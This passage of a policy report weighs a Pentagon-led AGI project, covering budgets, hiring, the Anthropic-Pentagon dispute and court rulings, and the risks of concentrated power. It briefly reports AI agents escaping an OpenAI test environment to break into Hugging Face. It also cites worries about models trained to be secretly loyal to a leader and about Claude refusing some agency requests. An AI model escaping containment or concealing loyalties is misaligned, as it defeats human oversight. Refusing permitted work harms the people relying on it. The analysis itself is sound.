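| The Pentagon's request for research and purchases together, 2027 | Over 750 |
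| The Pentagon's request for AI infrastructure, 2027 | 46 |

Three companies therefore planned to spend about four times as much in 2026 as a modern Manhattan Project would. The $29.5 billion would buy roughly 650,000 chips at the H100's price, or the equivalent of perhaps 1.3 to 1.8 million H100s at the estimated Blackwell price. SpaceX's Colossus 2 already had the equivalent of 1.1 million in mid-2026. The Pentagon could thus roughly match the computing power of one leading company site if Congress paid for all the chips and the Pentagon put them in one place.

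Berg and Ho's estimate suggests that a project would gain more from pooling computers than from spending money. They found that the spending they assumed roughly matched the existing trend in Nvidia's American sales. But those chips are split among several rival companies. If the government combined them, the largest project would have four or five times as much computing power as before, which Berg and Ho think would bring future models forward by about a year.

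Their estimate leaves out the income that companies would lose if their chips were pooled. The companies use many of their chips to serve paying customers, which helps pay for the next data centre. A government that took the chips would have to replace that income or accept slower growth later. If chip factories were already running at full capacity, extra public money would mostly raise prices or take chips from other buyers.

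Public money would add the most where investors see little return. Harris and Harris wanted it spent on security and control research, and the AI Arsenal would pay for secure, government-owned computers. That is a reasonable use of $46 billion, but it would not put the Pentagon ahead of the companies.

### Which budgets would pay

The Pentagon could hardly find $122 billion a year within its existing plans. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* recommends about $1.07 trillion for the year, and the project would take 11% of that. The project would cost almost as much as all the Pentagon's research did in 2025. It would also cost nearly nine times the 2027 bill's figure of about $14 billion for buying, maintaining and developing the F-35, the largest fighter programme.

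New money is more plausible, since the administration asked for $1.5 trillion for defence in 2027, an increase of 42%. Jay Hurst, the Pentagon's acting comptroller, told a press briefing that AI and data infrastructure were in a separate group of presidential priorities, along with the Golden Dome missile shield. He also described more than $100 billion in cheap loans, loan guarantees and direct purchases for defence suppliers, partly through Defense Production Act funds. An AI project could use similar tools to finance power plants or chip packaging.

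The administration requested part of the budget as one-time money, which it hoped Congress would pass through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Members of the Senate Appropriations Committee objected that lasting progress needs steady annual increases. They moved nearly $69 billion of the one-time request into the regular bill, including $9.4 billion for the Golden Dome missile shield, according to the committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*. An AI project needs steady funding at least as much as a missile shield does, because its chips are out of date within a few years.

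Late in the year, Senator Chris Coons, the senior Democrat on the defence spending subcommittee, said Congress was "out of time" for reconciliation. He expected a total nearer $1 trillion, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Creates Innovation Cell Focused On Long-Range Kill Chain Solutions*. The White House asked for munitions, a new battleship and Golden Dome to be exempted from the next continuing resolution. Presidential backing can help a new programme start early, but an AI project would be competing with these for that backing.

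### Hiring a team

A ministry that wanted full control of its models would hire its own people to train them, but federal pay limits make this difficult. The ordinary pay scale stopped at $195,200 in 2025. Congress lets DARPA and a few other offices pay a handful of scientists up to 150% of a cabinet secretary's salary, or about $376,000 that year.

AI companies pay far more than the civil service. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, writing as a former engineer at one of the leading companies, reports that Meta offered researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind packages worth tens of millions of dollars, yet still had not caught up with the leaders in early 2026. A research centre of the kind Esparza proposes could pay more than the civil service, but far less than Meta offered.

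Meta's experience also suggests that money alone does not produce a good team. Many of the most valuable researchers are already so rich that they choose jobs for the mission, the prestige or the problems they would work on. This could help a military project, because researchers who believed in its purpose might accept lower pay. OpenAI attracted strong researchers as a non-profit, before it could offer them much money. But a military project could equally suffer if most of those researchers disliked working for the military.

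In December 2025 the government launched Tech Force, which places early-career engineers in federal agencies for two years. The goal for the first group was 1,000. By May 2026 agencies had hired about 200, of whom only 10 had started work. By November about 500 were working, according to FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers*. Dawn Zimmer, the Energy Department's chief information officer, blamed lengthy onboarding. Another official, Pete Waterman, posted that the legal preference for veterans had made hiring difficult, and his agency then temporarily put him on leave.

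The Pentagon began its own version, War Force, in the summer of 2026. It aims to recruit hundreds of engineers with skills in AI, data and automation (Jamison, 2026, *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative*). *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation* (Tucker, 2026) describes it as a force of young people on two-year terms. Both programmes can supply people to deploy AI tools. Aschenbrenner's project would need only a few hundred researchers, fewer than Tech Force has already hired, but they would need experience training frontier models, which very few people have.

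Senior technology executives have been easier to bring in, at least part-time. In June 2025 the Army made four of them lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit called Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI. They agreed to serve about 120 hours a year, enough to give advice but not to run a laboratory. The commissions also gave military rank to people whose companies sell to the military or might want to.

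The same problem has led to a lawsuit over Project Meridian, a Pentagon study of future technology that Hegseth commissioned in September 2026. He named Elon Musk, the weapons entrepreneur Palmer Luckey and the former House speaker Newt Gingrich to lead it under Emil Michael. Three watchdog groups sued, arguing that the panel broke the law on open meetings and balanced membership. In November a judge called its activities "entirely opaque and closed to the public" and ordered the Pentagon to preserve the records, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'* (2026). The judge has not ruled on whether the panel is lawful.

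Security clearances would rule out many of the best candidates. MacroPolo, an American think tank, studied researchers who wrote leading AI papers in 2022 and found that 38% of the top researchers at American institutions had taken their first degree in China, slightly more than in the United States. Some have since become American citizens, but family and contacts abroad can still delay or prevent a clearance. A project could let people without clearances do the unclassified research, but Jhallard warns that dividing a company's staff this way creates new barriers between people who need to talk to each other.

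Some researchers also object to military work, as Google's staff did over Maven in 2018. In March 2026 employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting their employers' competitor Anthropic in its case against the Pentagon, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A brief by volunteers does not show what most researchers think, but a project would recruit from these same companies.

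### Contracting: the dispute with Anthropic

A ministry can get access to frontier models much sooner through contracts than through hiring. Its control over those models then depends on the contract terms, and the Pentagon and Anthropic began arguing about theirs in the autumn of 2025.

#### The terms

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of what followed. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's rules for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

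These prohibitions existed only in the contract. Once Anthropic had delivered a model to the Pentagon's systems, the company could not see how people used it, alter it or switch it off.

In talks about putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the law had not caught up with the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that all Pentagon AI contracts include the "any lawful use" wording.

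Hegseth's position had a sound basis, because elected officials and their appointees answer for military decisions and company executives do not. A commander also needs to know before an operation what the software will do. Anthropic said it knew the weaknesses of its own product, and it offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

#### The threat and the designation

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. Anthropic refused publicly on 26 February.

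The next afternoon Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. He formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo by Michael. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

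The Pentagon's leverage over Anthropic came from Hegseth's ban rather than from its spending. The ban threatened the company's dealings with thousands of defence contractors. Those dealings were worth far more than the July agreement, which was worth at most 0.25 per cent of what Anthropic later raised on the stock market.

#### The courts

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March. A 2010 provision lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier if "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 uses the words "any person" instead.

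Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco heard the case under the 2010 provision. She sided with Anthropic in a preliminary ruling on 26 March, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026), and in her final ruling on 27 August. By then the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could access models it had already delivered. Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them, and had denied it a fair process. She also noted that it was hardly consistent to treat a company as essential enough to compel and dangerous enough to ban. She left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

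The case under the 2018 act went straight to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court refused to suspend the designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in military supply during a conflict. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one, Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

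The majority held that the 2018 act does not require hostile intent, so a model that might refuse to work during an operation posed enough risk. It attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not to its public statements, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge thought the act did require malice, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains.

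The majority relied on two incidents that Lin had found unconvincing. In the first, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. In the second, an Anthropic executive reportedly questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, but Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The appeals judges had to decide only whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable, an easier test for the government to pass.

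#### December 2026

The designation under the 2018 act remains in force, but Lin's injunction blocks the one under the 2010 provision and the broader bans. Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request, warning in a brief that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors" (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

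Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full D.C. Circuit to take Anthropic's case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive. Until it does, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, defence contractors have to treat the exclusion as binding when contracting officers invoke it.

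Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He complained that Anthropic's terms forbade weapons development and battlefield management. Lin's account of the negotiations mentions only the two narrower prohibitions.

The terms OpenAI describes for its Pentagon contracts are hard to tell apart from Anthropic's. They prohibit mass domestic surveillance and the use of OpenAI's technology to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the safeguards OpenAI had agreed with the Pentagon as "safety theater". Without the full contracts, it is difficult to say whether OpenAI accepted weaker limits or simply had a better relationship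 with the Pentagon.

#### Several suppliers or one project

The Pentagon replaced Claude fairly quickly. Michael said it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work to other companies' models by September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He thought users of the Maven Smart System preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. Michael had good reason to present the change as a success, and Toh and Mullins reported in October that the military was struggling to remove Claude from critical systems.

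Users also need more than access to a good model. One official told Vincent that Claude on a home computer could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil could not run agents or connect to an inbox.

Michael concluded that relying on one model had been a mistake, since the leading company can change from month to month. The Pentagon could drop Anthropic because it could turn to Anthropic's rivals. Aschenbrenner's joint venture would merge those rivals, so a ministry that fell out with the merged company would have no other company to turn to.

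### What the Defense Production Act can force

Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court has ruled on whether the Act would have allowed it. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, a legal analysis written days after the threat, Rozenshtein (2026) argues that this depends on exactly what the government demands.

| Demand | Legal position |
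|---|---|
| Serve the Pentagon before other customers | Well established |
| Supply the existing model without the company's restrictions | Disputed, with the wording slightly favouring the government |
| Retrain the model so that it stops refusing | Weak |
| Hand over the company | Outside the Act's present powers |
| Keep the engineers in their jobs | Outside the Act's powers |

Agencies use the priority power routinely, and the commission's proposal for a DX rating relies on it. The dispute over restrictions would depend on broader wording, which lets the president make companies accept contracts and lets him allocate services "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. The government would argue that Claude without the two prohibitions is the same product on different terms, while Anthropic would argue that it does not sell that product to anyone. The regulations normally let a company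 refuse an order for something it does not supply. Presidents have hardly used the allocation power since the Korean War, when the government rationed steel, copper and aluminium.

Retraining looks much more like making a new product. In 2016 a magistrate judge in New York refused to make Apple help the government get into a locked iPhone, though the government was relying on a weaker law. Anthropic could also argue that its choices in training a model are speech protected by the First Amendment, a question the courts have not settled.

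The Act originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. The year before, the Supreme Court had ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A government that wanted to take over an AI company would therefore need a new law and probably a great deal of money to compensate shareholders.

Rozenshtein points out that a threat can work even if the law is unclear, because a company may give in to avoid a fight. Anthropic did not give in, and Hegseth turned to excluding it instead. The Act also expires unless Congress renews it. The extension in force at the time of the threat ran only to September 2026, so a project expected to last eight years could not safely depend on the Act.

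### Why a seized company might fall behind

If Congress passed such a law and a leading AI company was taken over, the government would get the buildings, chips and trained models. Jhallard argues that it might not be able to build the next model, because much of a company's knowledge about training is not written down.

In jhallard's account, nobody has a reliable recipe for a frontier model. Teams choose settings partly by instinct, some experiments work for reasons nobody can explain, and some training runs that looked ordinary disappoint. A few people in each specialism have learned from these failures what to try next. California does not enforce non-compete agreements, so those people could join a competitor the following week.

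Jhallard imagines how government pressure on Anthropic might escalate. Officials first obtain the existing model without restrictions, but within three months rivals have better ones. They demand the latest model, find that it refuses some military tasks, and force the company to retrain it. Staff work shorter hours and write more memos to protect themselves. Then three or four senior researchers leave, and their teams have to reorganise. Investors grow nervous, customers switch to competitors, and the company loses the income and user data that helped it improve. The government ends up in control of a company that is no longer at the frontier.

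Events have already gone against part of this thought experiment. The government labelled Anthropic a security risk, yet nine months later the company made the largest share sale in history. The later steps remain untested, because the government never took control of Anthropic or made it retrain a model, and Lin's rulings had limited the damage.

The argument about knowledge is stronger, but it has limits. Jhallard put the lead of American companies over Chinese ones at about seven months in early 2026. If competitors can rediscover most of what the leaders know in that time, a government with the computers and some of the staff could presumably do the same. It would still be about seven months behind the best companies, which might be good enough for analysing documents but would defeat the purpose of a project meant to lead the world.

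Seizing every leading AI company at once would leave researchers with fewer places to go, but they could still retire, move abroad or do just enough to keep their jobs. DuPont's engineers could build Hanford partly because physicists who wanted a bomb had worked out the principles and stayed to help. An AI project would need the same kind of willing help from the staff of the companies it had just seized.

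## Arguments for and against a single military AI project

The most careful comparison of one AGI project with several is *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of very advanced AI. Forethought thinks it very unclear whether merging Western AGI work would do good or harm, but its best guess is "probably net bad", because a merger would concentrate power. The paper does not cover who should host the project, and a defence ministry brings problems of its own.

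### Security

AI companies have commercial reasons to neglect security. A company that slows down to protect its models may lose its lead, and few customers will notice the better security. Harris and Harris quote a former OpenAI researcher who guessed that the company's leaders knew China had probably gained access to its systems but expected only mild punishment for poor security. Others disagreed. Harris and Harris add that Chinese spies are free to break into American laboratories, while American agencies may not spy on American companies. A discovery could therefore reach China's armed forces before it reached the Pentagon.

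A state project could pay for protection that the market does not reward. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop determined states from stealing model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. One project also has fewer networks to defend than five companies do.

But the government could help five companies with security, or make strict security a condition of operating. Forethought thinks the profits might be enough to make companies comply. Having fewer networks also does not always mean fewer ways in, because a very large project has more staff and buildings, and a foreign service can bribe or threaten any of the staff. Rivals would also try harder to break into a single project, and they might start before it had finished its defences. Soviet intelligence needed only a few sources at Los Alamos because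 so much of the bomb's design was in one place.

A merger would probably keep out weaker thieves, such as criminal groups, who cannot increase their effort much. China can increase its effort, so Forethought does not know whether it would be more or less likely to steal the model weights from a single project. Security is a good reason for the government to protect AI companies but a much weaker reason to merge them.

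### Speed

The main argument that a single project would be faster is Berg and Ho's estimate that pooling American chips would bring future models forward by about a year. Forethought expects a merger to lose some of that time through bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas. With only one project, researchers whose approach the director rejected could not take it to a competitor. The director could pay for several approaches, as Groves did, but Groves could compare them by measuring what each plant produced. Chessen and Martell want public money to support research that companies neglect, in case China succeeds with it.

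The extra year also helps less if China responds. Suppose that the United States starts with the seven-month lead that jhallard estimated, pooling adds twelve months, the upheaval of the merger costs five, and China pools its own chips in response and gains seven. The lead would then be

7 + 12 − 5 − 7 = 7 months

which is where it started. The five and the second seven are invented, and nobody has good figures for either. Chessen and Martell think a contest in construction would suit China, which planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and is expanding its power generation five times as fast as the United States.

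Speed could still make AI safer, because a country with a long lead has time to stop and check its models, whereas one with a rival close behind may not dare to. Forethought considers this possibility, but the lead only improves safety if the country stops to do those checks.

### Rivals

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that an openly declared project would invite attack. It predicts a stand-off called mutual assured AI malfunction, named after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one power tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, the others would sabotage its data centres to avoid falling under its power. Satellites would easily spot a giant compound in the desert. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. Eric Schmidt's think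 tank had proposed an AGI project on a military base two months before the paper.

Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks this prediction into three claims and gives his own odds for each:

1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70%).
2. If so, China takes action that delays American work by at least six months (60%).
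3. If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

The objection to an AI Manhattan Project needs only the first two claims, because sabotage would damage the project even if the United States carried on. Delaney's figures imply a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) that both are true. The actions he considers range from hacking training runs to killing researchers and launching nuclear strikes, with the milder ones much more likely. But his odds also cover a race run by private companies, so they do not measure how much a declared project would add to the danger.

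A national project would probably add to the risk that China acts against American AI development. Delaney points out that China has no obvious moment to act, because the United States can build up its computing power gradually. A law funding a national project to reach AGI first would give China a date, a location and a stated aim to react to. Delaney also notes that people who want deterrence to work should oppose the highest level of security, so that rivals can see what a project is doing and can hack it instead of bombing it. The security that Harris and Harris want could therefore make the stand-off more dangerous.

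Harris and Harris reply that the race has already begun and that rivals are just as likely to sabotage private companies. They cite China's pledge of a trillion yuan for AI infrastructure, made within days of the announcement of Stargate, OpenAI's data centre project. They value the pledge at $275 billion after adjusting for lower Chinese prices, though it was worth about $137 billion at the market exchange rate. They also mention reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had made some employees hand in their passports.

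This is good evidence that the Chinese government takes AI seriously, but weaker evidence that it is trying to reach AGI first. Delaney observes that more of China's influential figures seem to doubt that today's kind of language model can become superintelligent. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists the assumptions behind the case for racing, including that another country is racing or soon will be. An American project based on that assumption could cause another country to start racing.

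A RAND study compares the two countries to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by being selfish whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to mutual selfishness. Cooperation becomes possible if both governments decide that rushing is more dangerous than coming second.

In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, former Pentagon AI official Mark Beall argues that the United States should outcompete China commercially and militarily but sign a treaty on AGI, because he thinks neither country can win the AGI race. He would keep a Manhattan-scale project, open to allies, as a last resort if AGI development threatened the constitutional order. This sequence makes sense because a government can try diplomacy first and announce a project later, but it would struggle to convince anyone that it had cancelled one.

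### Safety

Companies find it hard to be careful when their competitors are not. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's policy on safeguards for its most capable models lets the company weaken its own requirements if a less cautious competitor gets ahead. A single project could set one standard for all American frontier work without the risk that a domestic rival would ignore it.

A government project could also test more often by adopting the strictest company rule. In 2025 OpenAI's rules called for new safety tests each time a model's effective computing power doubled. Anthropic's threshold was a fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. Effective computing power counts improvements in method as well as extra chips. Over a 64-fold increase, OpenAI would run the tests six times, Anthropic three times and Google DeepMind twice. Hastings-Woodhouse would also separate the people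 who estimate the risks from those who manage them, and let worried staff object anonymously through a representative. She takes no position on whether a government should start such a project.

The project would still compete with China. Forethought expects that a government would find it politically harder to pause at the crucial time, even with a longer lead, if it had justified merging the companies by the need to beat China.

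A defence ministry may be especially reluctant to pause. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 refers to "the AI arms race" in a passage about system design. Singh (2026), in *A Pentagon Memo Called It an "Arms Race." That Was the Point*, observes that the strategy presents the race as a settled fact without arguing for it. In September Dario Amodei called for AI development to slow down, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind later joined him. The Air Force secretary, Troy Meink, responded that the United States could not lose this race, according to *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt*, a report in the Hungarian newspaper Népszava that draws on Politico. President Trump sided with the Pentagon.

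Supporters and opponents of a single project can both cite that episode. The company heads wanted a slowdown but had no power to impose one on each other, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta refused to join them. A single project would have that power, but the officials who would run it did not want to slow down.

Barnett and Scher compare a national project with light regulation of companies, which is close to the present arrangement. They rate the danger of losing control of AI as high in both cases. In their view, a national project would lower the risk of misuse from high to low, because fewer people would have access to dangerous models, but raise the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule from medium to high. Both researchers want an international halt, and these ratings are their own judgements, but they identify the likeliest gain from a national project, which is keeping dangerous models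 away from criminals and terrorists.

Secrecy would remove some checks that exist now. Competing companies examine each other's models and publish safety research, partly to look more responsible than their rivals. A classified project would do much less of this, and academics could not test its models at all. Inspectors with security clearances could make up for some of the loss if they had the power to stop work.

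### Power

If the project succeeded, someone would have to decide what its models did. Harris and Harris warn that a political appointee on a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history. One person might be able to launch a crippling cyberattack or a mass persuasion campaign without anyone else agreeing or even knowing.

They look to nuclear weapons for safeguards, such as requiring several people to approve a major decision independently, but admit that these are harder to apply to AI. A launch crew can do little except choose a target and fire, whereas someone typing instructions to a model can ask for almost anything. The nuclear arrangement is also unpopular. Gibbons notes that members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's sole authority to use nuclear weapons first, and that polls find most Americans uncomfortable with that authority.

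Forethought worries that abuse would be harder to notice in a single project. With several companies, rival experts can recognise misconduct and have a reason to expose it. The leader of a single project could train models to be secretly loyal to him, and few outsiders would have the skill or access to find out. The government could spread some of the benefits by letting many companies sell services based on the project's models, but it could reverse that policy at any time. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the extreme case, in which the first project to build AGI becomes in effect a world government. That would require a very rapid jump in capability, and the note is explicitly unfinished.

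Defenders of a national project reply that power over AI is already in too few hands. Voters can remove a president, but they have no say over who runs OpenAI. Ackerman makes the case against the companies' owners, and Altman, one of the people he criticises, partly agreed in March 2026. He said that it "might be better" for the government to build AGI, although he thought this unlikely, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*.

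The reply is fair to the companies' critics, but it does not show that one owner is safer than four. A government can regulate or prosecute a company that abuses its power, and customers can leave it. Companies can also refuse the government. Anthropic's refusal to allow mass surveillance of Americans forced the Pentagon to argue about the subject in public. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) quotes an interview in which Emil Michael complained that the company wanted to "insert their policy preferences in the middle of an operation". Inside a single project, no supplier would be in a position to refuse.

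Reason argues that developers should build ethical limits into the models, because neither regulation nor government control can be trusted to protect liberty. But whoever trains a model chooses its limits, and in a single project that would be the director.

Sharing control among countries might help more. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* argues that letting one company or one country make decisions for all of humanity raises problems of legitimacy. It argues that a project run jointly by several democratic governments would probably have fewer of these problems, because no single president could direct it. But the partners would have to agree on a great deal, so they would lose much of the speed that makes a single leader attractive.

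Among the arguments against a single project, concentration of power is the hardest to answer because the remedies depend on the government restraining itself. By contrast, better security can reduce the risk of theft, and diplomacy can reduce the risk of sabotage.

### The comparison with the bomb

Groves had one product and one customer, whereas Chessen and Martell argue that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses in almost every field, so a country gains more from using it widely than from inventing it first. They also worry that a secret military project could make the public distrust AI. Many people came to fear nuclear power, partly because they associated it with weapons, even though Chessen and Martell count only 11 deaths from it in the United States in 70 years.

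Their alternative is a public, civilian programme modelled on Apollo. It would

- teach people to use AI and help small businesses adopt it, much as agricultural extension offices advise farmers;
- pay for uses such as personal tutoring, health care and defence against hackers;
- support safety research and kinds of AI that companies neglect;
- build shared collections of data and more power stations;
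- use diplomacy to keep competition with China from escalating.

Apollo is an odd model for parts of the programme that Chessen and Martell describe. It had one fixed goal, a deadline and a rival, and from 1964 its director was Samuel Phillips, an Air Force general who had run the Minuteman missile programme. Everyone could see whether astronauts had landed on the Moon, but teaching small businesses to use AI has no clear end point. The programme would need many agencies and a lot of patience, and a single leader would add little to it.

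Gibbons objects to the nuclear comparison on different grounds. Companies release AI models for the public to use and improve, which no government does with nuclear weapons. A president who controlled one military project would therefore control only part of the danger. To control the rest, the government would have to restrict what everyone else released.

The comparison with the Manhattan Project depends on whether very advanced AI would give the first country to build it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning military superiority that no rival could overcome. If it would, AI's civilian uses would not weaken the comparison. *Against racing to AGI* says the whole argument for racing depends on this assumption, because losing the race is much less frightening without it. Chessen and Martell reject the assumption and call the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" dangerous. Delaney gives one reason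 to doubt it, which is that even a superintelligent system might be unable to disable all of a rival's nuclear missiles before the rival fired some of them.

Recent events support both views. General-purpose models can now do real damage with little adaptation. In July 2026, according to Népszava, AI agents escaped from an OpenAI test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A model that can do this already resembles a weapon. But most military uses still need secret data, special equipment and trained people. An air force could buy much of its AI on the open market, as it does steel and electricity, and keep secret only what it makes with it.

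Openness also helps rivals. RAND's *How AI Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025) includes a scenario called "Cold War 2", in which decentralised AGI development strengthens America's rivals, especially China. Chessen and Martell answer that knowledge of AI has already spread too widely to contain. They are probably right about the general methods, but a government can still protect the weights of particular models.

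### A defence ministry as host

Most of these objections would apply equally to a project in the Energy Department, but a defence ministry would make some of them worse.

| Objection | Any single national project | What a defence ministry adds |
|---|---|---|
| Rich target for spies | Applies, whoever owns the site | Guards and counterintelligence staff, which help |
| Less competition | Applies | Slower purchasing, unless Congress grants exemptions |
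| Provoking rivals | Applies if the goal is to win a race | A peaceful purpose is harder to claim |
| Reluctance to pause | Applies if the government wants to beat China | Officials whose job is to stay ahead of China |
| Concentrated power | Applies | Direct command by the president and more secrecy |
| Poor fit with a general technology | Applies partly | Civilian uses come second |

Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore have civilians lead her safety board even in a project with military goals. She points to the Interim Committee, which advised the president on atomic energy in 1945. Even during the war, officials saw that atomic energy would have civilian uses and should not stay under military control. She does not want to copy the committee exactly, because the four physicists who advised it were not full members. Many Manhattan Project scientists also disagreed with the physicists' support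 for using the bomb on Japan.

People are most likely to want a military project when they think time is short. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on exercises in which participants advised the US government after the arrival of AGI. Those who thought the first country to get AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual processes. A government that thinks this way is unlikely to set up a board that can overrule it. Harris and Harris want the checks in place before anyone needs them, so Congress would have to write them into law while the project was still hypothetical.

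## 2025 and 2026: procurement reform and the new single-leader AI projects

No military project to build frontier models existed in December 2026, but the procurement system such a project would have to use had changed a good deal since spring 2025. The Pentagon had also begun to put single leaders in charge of smaller AI projects.

### The overhaul of 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed several orders on government purchasing. He told the Pentagon to prefer commercial products, to use other transaction agreements more often, and to consider cancelling any major weapon programme that was more than 15% behind schedule or over budget. He also told officials to cut the federal purchasing regulation to little more than the law requires.

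In August the Pentagon began to dismantle the joint requirements process. In its place, according to the national security news site The Cipher Brief, one new board matches the military's priorities to money, and a second group works with companies on experiments before anybody writes a detailed specification. The Joint Acceleration Reserve funds products that have worked as prototypes but that no service has yet budgeted to buy. Many products used to be abandoned at that stage.

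Hegseth announced the largest change in November 2025. He put the main stages of purchasing under portfolio acquisition executives, who each control a group of related programmes. They can trade cost and performance for earlier delivery, and contracting staff work inside their teams. Hastings (2026), in *Discussion on Hegseth memo*, quotes the principle behind the change: "Speed to capability delivery is now our organizing principle". In the Army radio example, the executive could accept a radio that met 85% of the specification, send it to the squads and improve it later.

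These executives come closer to Groves's position than most purchasing officials have since the war, but they do not fully control their staff. Steve Blank, a Stanford lecturer who has long advised the military on buying from start-ups, told The Cipher Brief that most people would stay in their existing organisations and be assigned to a portfolio. He expected the Pentagon to organise portfolios by ways of fighting or kinds of technology. A frontier AI portfolio would fit that structure, so a government that wanted a single leader could start there without creating a new kind of office.

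Congress wrote part of the overhaul into the fiscal 2026 defence act, which became law on 18 December 2025. The act drew on two bills, the SPEED Act in the House and Senator Wicker's FoRGED Act, which *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) calls transformational. But the reforms did not change the annual budget calendar, so the Pentagon office that waited twenty months for money to buy a computing cluster would wait about as long today, unless the Joint Acceleration Reserve held enough money in the right appropriation category.

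### A committee on AGI

The same act ordered the defence secretary to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) requires the committee to write a policy for AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that "approach or achieve artificial general intelligence". The committee must also forecast how such systems might develop, assess whether rival countries are pursuing AGI, and work out how commanders could override an advanced system.

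The act lists the committee's thirteen members by post, and the defence secretary can add more. They include the deputy defence secretary, the second-ranking officer of every service, four under secretaries and the head of the CDAO. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs lead the committee together. It only advises, which thirteen senior officials meeting once a quarter can probably do, but they could not run a laboratory.

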